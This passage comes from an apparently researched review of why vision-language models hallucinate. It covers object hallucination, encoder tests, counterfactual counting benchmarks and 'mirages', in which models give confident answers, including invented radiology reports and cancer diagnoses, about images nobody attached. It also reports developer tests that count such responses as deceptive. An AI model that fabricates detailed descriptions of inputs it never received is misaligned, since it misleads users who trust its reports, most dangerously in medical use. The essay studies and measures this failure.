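Xu and colleagues also asked LLaVA ten questions about each of a large number of images and selected 500 images with no wrong answers and 500 with at least one. The similarity between the model's representations of an image and of its caption averaged 0.158 in the first group and −0.122 in the second. In another comparison, they mapped which regions of each image most influenced the model's output. These maps were 5.1% more spread out (measured by entropy) when the model overlooked an object than when it correctly reported one,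 and 6.2% less spread out when it reported an absent object than when it correctly said an object was absent.

A crowded photograph could produce the first result without any fault in the encoder, because it gives the model more chances to go wrong and is harder to summarise in a caption. The maps depend on the model's final output, so they reflect the language model as well as the encoder. Some evidence also counts against low similarity as a cause. Jing and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.03 between LLaVA-7B's image vectors and MSCOCO captions, but training the connector to increase it changed POPE accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.1 points.

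Finally, Xu and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA change a correct answer to a wrong one, moving each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They infer that the model's visual representations lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. But the procedure searches for any change that will flip the output of the whole model, and image classifiers have long been vulnerable to similar attacks. The result therefore doesn't show that the model gets ordinary photographs wrong for the same reason.

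Training LLaVA to distinguish the altered images from the originals raised its average POPE accuracy from 84.2% to 88.1%. When Xu and colleagues used the same procedure with false captions written by GPT-5.5 instead of the altered images, accuracy reached only 84.9%. The difference favours a visual cause, but the altered images had an advantage because they targeted the model's answers to questions about objects, which POPE also uses.

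### Testing the encoder by itself

Jing and colleagues tested the parts of LLaVA separately. When they replaced each POPE image with a written list of the objects in it, the language models taken from LLaVA answered between 99.3% and 100% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the main fault must lie in the encoder or the connector. However, a written list is unambiguous, so the result shows that the language model follows clear evidence but gives little indication of how it weighs a blurry shape against a strong expectation. On questions about the relations between objects, the 7B model was right less often with the relations written out (63.2%) than with the image (67.6%).

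The connector seems to preserve most of the information from the encoder, at least about an object's category. Jing and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 13B model's image vectors before and after the connector. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 72.0% to 70.8%.

Researchers tested the encoder by giving CLIP an image and two sentences of the form "There is a/an [object] in the image", one naming an object that was present and the other an object that was absent. CLIP passed if it matched the image more closely with the true sentence. In one example, it gave a probability of 82% to the sentence naming a nonexistent bed over the one naming a bird, and LLaVA also reported a bed. CLIP chose correctly for 83.3% of the random pairs in POPE, while LLaVA answered 91.3% of the random questions correctly.

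That second figure is for the 13B model, and the 7B model scored 87.4%. The gap reverses on the adversarial questions, where CLIP scored 86.0%, the 7B model 85.1% and the 13B model 84.3%. On these numbers alone, CLIP appears better than the full model at the questions that depend most on resisting expectation.

But CLIP had the easier task, because it only had to rank two sentences for the same image, while LLaVA had to answer "yes" or "no" to one question at a time. Signal detection theory treats each judgement as a noisy measurement compared with a cut-off. Under its standard assumptions, choosing correctly between two options 86% of the time corresponds to about 78% accuracy on separate yes/no questions, and 83.3% corresponds to about 75%. After this correction, both versions of LLaVA do better than CLIP on both kinds of question.

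This is a problem for the conclusion that the encoder failed to perceive the objects. Everything LLaVA learns about a picture comes through its encoder. Text alone helps little on POPE, so if LLaVA answers more accurately than CLIP's own matching of images and sentences, the encoder's output must contain information that the matching doesn't use. A plausible reason is that CLIP summarises the whole image in one vector before comparing it with a sentence, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch. The 83.3% measures how well CLIP matches images with sentences, and the encoder may represent considerably more.

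Ren and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the encoder generally detects objects correctly when LLaVA fails, from an accuracy of 83.0%. The two figures are almost identical, but they come from very different tests:

| | CLIP on LLaVA's failed questions | CLIP on pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Random POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong | One present and one absent object for each image |
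| Text | "A photo of a [object]" | "There is a/an [object] in the image" |
| Decision | Whether the similarity is high enough to count as "present" | Which sentence is more similar |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy of the best fixed answer | 82% | 50% |

The two results are compatible. An accuracy of 83% is barely better than the best fixed answer on the failed questions but far above chance on the pairs, although one pair in six is still wrong. CLIP could easily produce both results if its similarity scores are usually higher for present objects than for absent ones but are still too high for many absent objects. That would also explain why it accepted most of the absent objects in the failed questions.

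The samples also differ in the kind of error they contain. In the results of Ren and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors on random questions were mostly failures to report an object that was present. For the same model and type of question, the precision and recall that Xu and colleagues report imply that about three in five errors were reports of an object that was absent. Differences in the wording of the prompts or in the method of choosing words from the model's distribution could explain this. The "hallucinated cases" in one study may therefore be mostly the opposite error from those in another, and the two errors need not have the same cause.

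Neither test can show how often the encoder is at fault, because both rely on CLIP's single summary vector. A fairer test would be to train a classifier on the patch vectors that the language model receives, then run it on questions the full model got wrong, with separate results for absent and present objects. If the classifier could reliably identify absent objects as absent, the language model would be failing to use evidence it had. Otherwise, the evidence would probably be too weak or too hard to extract.

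### Unusual images and missing images

If perception is the main problem, errors should increase when an image is hard to see or shows something rare in the encoder's training data. LLaVA-7B's results on a version of POPE built from NoCaps, a collection chosen for its novel objects, partly fit this prediction. Jing and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on random questions was 84.8%, compared with 87.4% on the original POPE. On adversarial questions it was 74.8%, compared with 85.1%. Unfamiliar objects may be harder to see, but that alone does not obviously explain the larger drop on adversarial questions, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the image. The two versions use different photographs and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

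The perception view also predicts that a model should confuse things that look alike, as with the microwave and the television, even when the wrong answer is unlikely. The model should have little trouble with a rare combination of familiar objects if each is clearly visible. The increase in hallucination on new pairs of objects in the 2018 captioning study is therefore hard to explain on this view, unless an unfamiliar setting makes the objects themselves harder to recognise.

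Counterfactual images test this view better. CLIP's training captions probably seldom mention how many legs a dog has, so its vectors may not record the number precisely. But if poor counting were the whole explanation, a model shown a five-legged dog should sometimes answer "three" or "six", and it should miscount ordinary dogs too. If it nearly always answers "four" for both, an expectation that dogs have four legs must be determining its answer when it is uncertain. And if a few worked examples in the prompt get it to count correctly, the encoder can't have discarded the information about the fifth leg.

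Poor perception can't by itself explain why a model confidently answers a question about a missing or all-black image instead of objecting. When Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a licence plate in a photograph that nobody had attached, there was no plate to misread, so a better encoder would not have helped. The encoder does process an all-black image, but an encoder that can tell a cat from a dog should easily recognise a black rectangle. Better perception might help a model notice that a chest X-ray is the wrong image for a question about a car, but not that an X-ray belongs to the wrong patient.

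Defenders of the view can reply that the failures may have different causes. Xu and colleagues call visual errors a "complementary" cause of object hallucination and expect them to matter most when answers are short, because a long description gives the language model more of its own text to build on. Their training results fit this, since the method that raised POPE accuracy by 3.9 points reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object only from 50.8% to 49.4%. Che and colleagues also accept that one hallucinated object can have several overlapping causes.

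This reply is reasonable, but it means that poor perception does not explain all three failures. The language prior is also needed to explain why so many of the errors are sensible guesses, since weak visual evidence makes a model uncertain without favouring the usual answer. If both causes contribute, a better encoder should reduce object hallucination and help with some unusual images, but a model that receives no image should keep answering as often as before.

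## The view that blind answering is a separate failure of training

The third explanation is that training rewards models for answering questions about images and seldom rewards them for declining. This would account for why a model answers at all when it should point out that there is no image, which neither a strong prior nor weak perception explains. If it is right, blind answering is a separate failure, and a model with excellent vision and sensible priors could still do it.

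This fits Asadi and colleagues' distinction between hallucinations, in which a model misdescribes a real photograph, and mirages, in which it answers as if it had a photograph when it has none. Mirages can also be harder to catch. If a model hallucinates a fork, anyone who has the photograph can check whether the fork is there. But when a mirage is correct and comes with plausible visual details, neither the answer nor the explanation reveals that the model had no image.

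### What the models invented

When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, it wrote a report in the standard radiology format, describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. When asked about the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed features that would support its answer. Gemini-3-Pro described a missing newspaper as Spanish, but as Chinese when its reasoning was set to "low".

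These answers don't fit the simplest version of the language-prior view, in which the question favours one usual answer. The question about the slide has many possible answers, and the models seem to pick one and then add details that agree with it.

The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five types of missing image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a skin mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diagnoses.

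Most moles are harmless, so a model that guessed from how often diseases occur would rarely diagnose melanoma. The model's guesses may instead reflect which images people publish and write about. However, the prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to find a disease. GPT-5 described a normal chest X-ray in response to a simpler question.

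### How much the mirage rate depends on the prompt

The average mirage rate above 60% on the Phantom-0 questions comes from tests of models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it doesn't cover the newest models. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

Asadi and colleagues sent these questions without further instructions. When they added an instruction typical of benchmark prompts, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Stating the number of attachments also raised the rates sharply. In the companies' own chat applications, the models pointed out missing images more often than they did through the programming interfaces for developers. But that advantage disappeared when the user claimed to have attached something.

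A mirage rate therefore depends on the prompt and interface as well as the model. Some of the increase may come from the model relying on the user's message, since mentioning one attachment implies that there is an image. This can't explain the original result, although those questions also presuppose an image by referring to "this chest X-ray".

The judging method adds some uncertainty to the results. The judge accepted any lack of confidence, so it would not count a response that invents an X-ray but says the diagnosis is unsure. It could also count too many mirages, because a model could take "What phase is the moon in?" as a question about tonight's sky and answer it without describing a picture. The researchers reduced this problem by adding "Answer based on the image" to ambiguous questions. GPT-5 also judged its own responses. With ten questions per category, one response changes a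 category's rate by ten percentage points.

### Accuracy without the images

To calculate mirage scores, Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range. For every model and benchmark, the images added less accuracy than the model achieved without them.

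That last result is weaker than it sounds for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark that the study reduced to 430 yes/no questions. Guessing gets about 50% of these right, so the images can add at most about 50 points. Even a model that used every image perfectly would come close to meeting the condition.

The benchmarks with more answer options are more informative. The table gives GPT-5.1's results on three of them. The last column gives the ratio of the scores without and with images, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from each.

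| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Mirage score after subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 still keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when the images are removed. The MMMU-Pro result is especially striking because that benchmark already excludes questions that text-only models could answer.

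Some of the clues probably come from the benchmarks themselves. Asadi and colleagues found that when Gemini-3-Pro answered without images, it was more accurate if the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those datasets or had been trained on some of the questions. All the prompts used for the mirage scores named the benchmark.

To find out how well a model could score using only such patterns, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of roughly 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model had been released about nine months before the benchmark. They trained it on 100,000 of the training questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test, the fine-tuned model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and scored more than 10%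 above the average radiologist.

This is convincing evidence that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from its text. It is much weaker evidence about the frontier models and the radiologists, because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and they had not. The question-only systems in early VQA research had the same kind of advantage.

### Being able to guess and ignoring the image

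A model that answers 44% of a benchmark's questions without images may still use the images fully when it has them, just as a person who can guess that a banana is yellow may still look at it. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

Their method for cleaning benchmarks, B-Clean, provides some evidence on the matter. They test each model without images and remove every question that at least one of them answers correctly. They then test all the models with images on what is left. Using GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, they removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Accuracy with images changed as follows:

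| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

When given the images, the models correctly answered at least two thirds of the MMMU-Pro questions that all of them had got wrong without images, which they could hardly have done if they ignored the images. On the equivalent MicroVQA questions, they did about as well as random guessing. They may have favored guesses based on the text over the images, but these questions may also need finer vision than the models have, or contain errors.

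The filter also removes some questions on which a model did use the image. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. B-Clean kept only about 37 of the questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly. So at least 148 of the questions on which the image helped GPT-5.1 must have been removed because one of the Gemini models had guessed the answers.

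Many of those guesses may have been luck. If three models picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. If the text gave away the answers to particular questions, the three models should tend to succeed on the same ones. On MicroVQA they barely did. The filter would have kept 21% of the questions if the models' successes were unrelated, and it kept 23%. The overlap was clearer on MedXpertQA-MM (18% expected, 26% kept) and MMMU-Pro (15% expected, 25% kept), which suggests that the text of those benchmarks contains clues that all three models can use.

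Asadi and colleagues note that B-Clean scores are only meaningful for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They also point out that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases the second and third models swapped places, but the final gaps between them were only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be due to chance.

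### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which they asked the same question without mentioning the missing image. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks in the table above. On MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate in mirage mode in 23 of 30 subjects, less accurate in five, and equally accurate in two. If the prompts were equally good and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

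The researchers infer that the model works in two ways. When it recognizes that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. Otherwise, it behaves as though it had an image and draws on associations that it doesn't use when reasoning cautiously. If so, the usual check underestimates how many questions a model can answer without the image.

The comparison shows that a model's text-only answer to a question can change with the wording around the question, but it is weaker evidence for two ways of working. The test covered only one model. The added instruction revealed that the image was missing, but it also asked for a guess and a written reason, and it conflicted with an earlier instruction to answer from the image. Any of these could reduce accuracy. A prompt that disclosed the missing image but still asked for the correct answer would separate some of these effects. Asadi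 and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as an inference that still needs testing. A later study, which trained probes on models' internal activations, proposes both invented internal images and textual bias as mechanisms.

### The cost of ignoring the image

Asadi and colleagues suspect that blind answering begins in training. A person asked about an image would look at it, but the model only has to predict the reference answer, which is often easier to do from its knowledge of text. Ahmed and colleagues express this idea mathematically.

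Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reference answer. Using base 2, the penalty is in bits. The lowest average penalty that a model can reach from the question and the image is H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A once the question Q and the image V are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A|Q), the uncertainty given the question alone. The difference is the cost of ignoring the image:

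H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. It is small when the answers are easy to predict from the questions.

Suppose that every question is a yes/no question and the image always settles it. A model that uses the image perfectly has a penalty of zero. The best model that ignores the image gives "yes" a probability equal to the share of questions for which "yes" is correct:

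| Share of "yes" answers | Penalty when the answer is "yes" | Penalty when the answer is "no" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits |
| 90% | 0.152 bits | 3.322 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 99% | 0.014 bits | 6.644 bits | 0.081 bits |

In the 90% row, the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469. When 99% of the answers are "yes", ignoring the image adds only 0.081 bits of loss per question, although the image contains everything needed to answer correctly.

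Predictable answers also weaken the training signal for using the image. For a yes/no question, the size of the correction in each training step depends on how far the model's probability was from the right answer. For the model that ignores the image, this distance averages 0.50 when 50% of the answers are "yes", 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that long training on text brings a language model close to the best text-only solution before visual training begins. The visual part of the system then receives little signal to improve, an effect known as gradient starvation.

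Ahmed and colleagues say in their abstract that a model that ignores the image belongs to the optimal set of the standard loss, but their proposition shows only that its loss is nearly optimal when the answers are predictable. If the image carries any information about the answer, ignoring it raises the loss, even if only slightly, so the model with the lowest loss uses the image.

How much a model loses by ignoring the image also varies greatly between types of data. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on questions from ten domains and found that at least one model answered 46.1% of them correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in one domain and 77.3 in another. They caution that such counts do not estimate the mutual information, but the loss is unlikely to be small in the domain with the 77.3-point gain.

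The argument also doesn't describe what many blind-answering models do. Ahmed and colleagues use "mirage solution" only for a model whose answers never change with the image and whose loss is nearly optimal. The open models that Lan and colleagues tested clearly used the images in POPE, yet six of the seven never chose "unknown" when the image was missing. These models answered blindly without being mirage solutions, so the small increase in loss from ignoring images can't fully explain blind answering.

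Based on the same theory, Ahmed and colleagues add a second loss to training. For each question, this loss compares the correct image with several incorrect ones and rewards the model when the correct image raises the probability of the reference answer the most. A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so it no longer minimises the combined loss.

The comparison helps less when the answers are predictable. Their theorem limits the benefit that any model can get from it to I(A;V|Q), which is also how much ignoring the image raises the original loss. If the two losses have equal weight, adding the comparison can at most double the total penalty for ignoring the image, from 0.081 bits to 0.162 in the 99% example. The comparison also doesn't teach the model how to respond when no image is right, so their method, TIDE, has a second stage that trains models to decline. With both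 stages, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

### Inputs that training leaves out

A second proposition from Ahmed and colleagues directly addresses missing images. If every training question comes with its own image, the training loss doesn't depend on what the model would do with a missing image or somebody else's X-ray. Even perfect performance on the training data would therefore not determine how the model behaves in those cases.

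The model must still produce something, and the researchers suggest what it might be. Suppose, they write, that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(answer | question, no image) = the average of p(answer | question, image), weighted by how likely each image is given the question

They then approximate this average by the answer for the single most likely image. On this account, the model imputes an image, meaning it fills in the missing image with a likely one, and answers as though it had received it. This could also explain the excess of diseases in the invented diagnoses, because the images people collect and ask about tend to show something noteworthy.

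The first step of this argument, that training leaves the behaviour undetermined, follows from the definition of the loss. The averaging is an assumption. Even if the proposition is true, a model could equally well have learned from text to ask for a missing attachment.

Approximating the average over possible images with a single image also requires that nearly all the likely images support the same answer. Suppose that 70% of the X-rays that accompany the question "Is there a fracture?" show one. Averaging over them gives "yes" a probability of about 70%, while the single most likely X-ray gives "yes" a probability near 100%. Gemini-3-Pro's 200 attempts at each diagnosis produced a range of diseases and some normal results, which is closer to sampling a different image each time than to always using the same one.

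The averaging account is also hard to tell apart from the language-prior view. If the model weights images by how often they occur in the training data, the average must equal p(answer | question), the answer distribution given the question alone. A model that fills in a missing image and a model that follows its language prior would then give the same answers at the same rates. The training view therefore doesn't need a different source for the answers, but it adds a reason why declining is never an option for the model. The odds formula in the first section leaves that option out.

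Blind answering might also overlap with object hallucination here. If training never rewards "I can't tell", a model will also have to choose between "yes" and "no" when a photograph is too dark to show whether there is a fork, and some hallucinations could come from this. But when a ring-shaped soccer ball is clearly visible, declining to answer would be wrong, and training a model to decline more often would not teach it to report the right shape.

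The premise that training never includes such inputs is too strong. Ahmed and colleagues mention VizWiz, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions about images, and earlier training data with instructions about absent objects. They designed TIDE to go further by keeping the question the same and changing only the image, so that the image alone determines whether the model should decline. In Lan and colleagues' results, two models usually chose "unknown" for heavily corrupted images but never for missing ones, which fits the idea that what a model learns about one kind of unusable input may not carry over to another.

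### Developers' tests with missing images

OpenAI tested its models for this failure before the Mirage study appeared. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often the responses were deceptive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of the launch announcement, gives the o3 rate as 86.7% and describes the responses as confident answers about images that did not exist.

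OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including requests from which it had removed important content such as an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The training view would predict a drop like the one from 87% to 9%. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates this part of the training.

At first sight, 9% is hard to square with the averages above 60% on Phantom-0, which also included GPT-5 models. The tests differ in several respects:

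- OpenAI's test closely resembles a situation that GPT-5 had practised, while Phantom-0 also covers medical scans, handwriting, paintings and other material.
- OpenAI reported the reasoning version of GPT-5. The Phantom-0 average covers several companies' models, including versions with little or no reasoning.
- OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive, which may be a narrower category than mirages.

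The contents of the questions can't be the only reason, because o3 answered most of the CharXiv questions blindly. GPT-5 plausibly learned to notice missing images in requests like those it had trained on, but only partly carried this over to other requests. Testing GPT-5 and o3 on both sets of questions with the same judge would show whether this explanation is right.

OpenAI's next published results show that such improvements can be lost. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking on the missing-image test, separating prompts with strict output requirements from those with lenient ones. With strict requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer, the rate of blind answering rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2. With lenient requirements, it rose from 34.1% to 54%.

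OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing instructions over declining when the two conflicted. A model that may only output an integer can't report a missing chart without breaking its instructions. Similarly, the models in the Mirage study had to select exactly one answer on several benchmarks. But this can explain only part of the increase, because the rate also rose by 20 points with lenient requirements, and the strict requirements had made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

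These figures are not directly comparable with the 9% for GPT-5, because OpenAI describes the later test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, whereas the earlier one counted deceptive responses. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is safer, and it shows that missing-image behaviour can get worse while other kinds of honesty improve. Between those two versions, the share of deceptive responses fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in ordinary ChatGPT traffic and barely changed when browsing tools failed, from 9.4% to 9.1%.

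OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not include the missing-image test in its safety evaluations, but it does check for deception in conversations representative of user traffic. If few users forget to attach an image, such a check could miss a failure that is common when the image is absent. OpenAI does report a related weakness on health questions, where GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking more context when information might be missing.

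Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucination, which includes responses to prompts that refer to missing context. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model a score of 93.8% (higher is better), up from 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model in the comparison. The category covers more than missing images, and a model could learn to notice a missing document while still describing a photograph that nobody attached.

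## Which kinds of unusual image make models fall back on expectation

The language-prior view predicts errors mainly where the true answer differs from the usual one, even if the picture is clear. The perception view predicts errors whenever an image is blurred, rare or oddly drawn, whether or not it contradicts an expectation. The training view gives little basis for predicting how models will handle a clear picture of something strange.

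A pencil sketch of an ordinary dog is unlike most photographs, but "four" is still the correct number of legs. A sharp photograph of a five-legged dog may look like the training photographs in every other respect, yet "four" is wrong. Comparing such cases should show whether distance from the training data is enough to cause the failures, although a model that ignored the sketch and relied on expectation would still answer correctly. Images that contradict expectation reveal this reliance, but other unusual images may cause it too.

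### One question with three pictures

ViLP, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues that includes the ring-shaped soccer ball, has 300 questions, each with three pictures and three answers. One picture fits the answer people would expect from the question, and the other two require different answers. For example, people asked to name the tall animal with the longest neck would guess a giraffe, but in the other pictures the animal is an elephant or a camel. Each question begins with a statement that points towards the expected answer.

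Luo and colleagues chose the questions and pictures to meet these conditions, where each δ is a threshold:

- P(expected answer | question) ≥ δ₁
- P(unexpected answer | question, image) ≥ δ₂
- P(unexpected answer | question) ≤ δ₄ and P(expected answer | question, image) ≤ δ₄

A further threshold, δ₃, requires the image to change the answer probabilities substantially.

In the odds formula, the odds from the question alone must be at least δ₁ ÷ δ₄ in favour of the expected answer, and adding the image must shift them to at least δ₂ ÷ δ₄ in favour of the unexpected one. With made-up thresholds of 0.9 for δ₁ and δ₂ and 0.05 for δ₄, both ratios are 18 to 1, so the visual evidence must favour the unexpected answer by at least 18 × 18 = 324 to 1. The pictures must therefore be very clear, at least to people, since Luo and colleagues used human expectations as their guide. A given model may not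 have the same prior or get equally strong evidence from the image.

People answered about 98% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 66.17%. A system that ignored the pictures would answer at most one in three correctly, so GPT-4o must have used them to some extent. But the score doesn't show how many of its errors matched the expected answer. The opening statements also make the errors harder to interpret, because a model may be following what the user just told it.

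### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, avoided such hints by asking neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked each picture by hand. Five models from 2025 averaged 2.12% accuracy. GPT-4.1 did best with 9.52%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none right.

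The study also covered altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Average accuracy across all seven subjects was 17.05%, and about 76% of the answers on altered images matched the ones the researchers had listed in advance as expected. Changing the image resolution made little difference. Repeating each experiment five times changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

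All five models scored 100% on the unaltered images, which Vo and colleagues take as proof that they recognise the subjects. The score shows that the models know a puma has four legs, but not that they can count them, since they could have recalled the fact. In a yes/no version of the test, the models were asked whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", or the equivalent question for another subject, and were right only 25.11% of the time. This is well below chance, but the correct answer for altered images was always "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" could have contributed.

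Removing the background had a larger effect than any change of wording. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background encourages the expected answer. But a cut-out object may also be easier to see, so perception could explain part of the gain. Expected answers fell by about 41 percentage points but correct answers rose by only 21, so roughly half of the lost expected answers became other wrong counts.

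Vo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of visual encoders, and these reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting, which suggests that the encoders represent the extra leg. This kind of test could settle the disagreement over CLIP described earlier, but it requires access to a model's internal vectors. The companies behind the five main models don't provide that access, so the result must come from other models.

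### Expectations that come from the picture

The patterned grids test whether a model can fall back on expectation without using knowledge of the world. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell rises regularly from the edge of the grid to the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. When asked about that cell, the models gave the correct count 22.44% of the time and the number that fits the pattern 43.45% of the time. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models can't have learned the expected number from text and must have taken it from the surrounding cells.

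Models make a similar error when they say that a three-legged bird has two legs. A model that had only the words "How many legs does this animal have?" would probably guess four, so to answer two it has to recognise a bird in the picture. The model uses the image to identify the kind of thing shown, then reports what is usual for that kind. The error is therefore different from blind answering, and it isn't quite a language prior in the sense of an answer favoured by the words alone.

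Later results support this account. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, replaced specific names in their questions with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change in the errors. They then blurred everything in the pictures except the parts to be counted. This made the subject harder to recognise, and accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 percentage points. The gain is small, but the visible parts often still reveal the subject, as when a feather or a thin, clawed leg suggests a bird.

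### Added parts and missing parts

CounterCount consists of 554 pairs of images. In each pair, one image shows a subject with the usual number of some part and the other shows it with a different number, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Alzahrani and colleagues mostly kept the numbers small to reduce the effect of ordinary difficulty with counting. They tested 16 models with four answer options per question. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority answer of 25 people for each image, which tends to be more accurate than one person's answer. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people answering under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%, depending on the test.

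The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

Accuracy on the ordinary images didn't decline as the number of parts increased, as we would expect if the models were counting, since a spider's eight legs should be harder to count than a cat's single tail. On the altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. This pattern makes sense if the models recall the number for ordinary images and have to count when recall gives the wrong answer.

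Images with an added leg can't fully separate expectation from poor perception. A model that fails to detect a dog's fifth leg will answer "four", and so will one that relies on the usual number of legs. Images with missing parts are a better test, because failing to detect parts should make the count too low. To answer "four" for a three-legged dog, a model has to count a leg that isn't there.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with missing parts, compared with 22% to 36% of those with added parts. Overlooking details would produce the opposite pattern, so this is some of the best evidence that models fill in missing parts from expectation. These errors also resemble object hallucination, since the model reports something absent. The researchers checked that the edited areas were fully visible, and people given the same options almost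 always chose the number shown. This makes it less likely that models answered "four" because they reasonably assumed a missing leg was hidden behind another.

The gap between 2.12% accuracy in one study and 49.5% in the other isn't a measure of how much models have improved, because CounterCount includes much more obvious changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. Its multiple-choice format doesn't explain the gap, since accuracy was still 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves. Vo and colleagues also found poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out after their five main models.

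CounterCount covers several models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on altered ones. Two much smaller open models did better on the altered images, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some images were digitally altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised average accuracy to 53.8%.

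Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. In support, they report that accuracy rose by 3.3 points when they amplified the attention that 14 open models gave to the parts to be counted. They tried 12 settings and kept the best for each model, so some of this gain may be luck. None of their interventions closed more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images, so most of the gap could still have another cause.

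### What worked examples change

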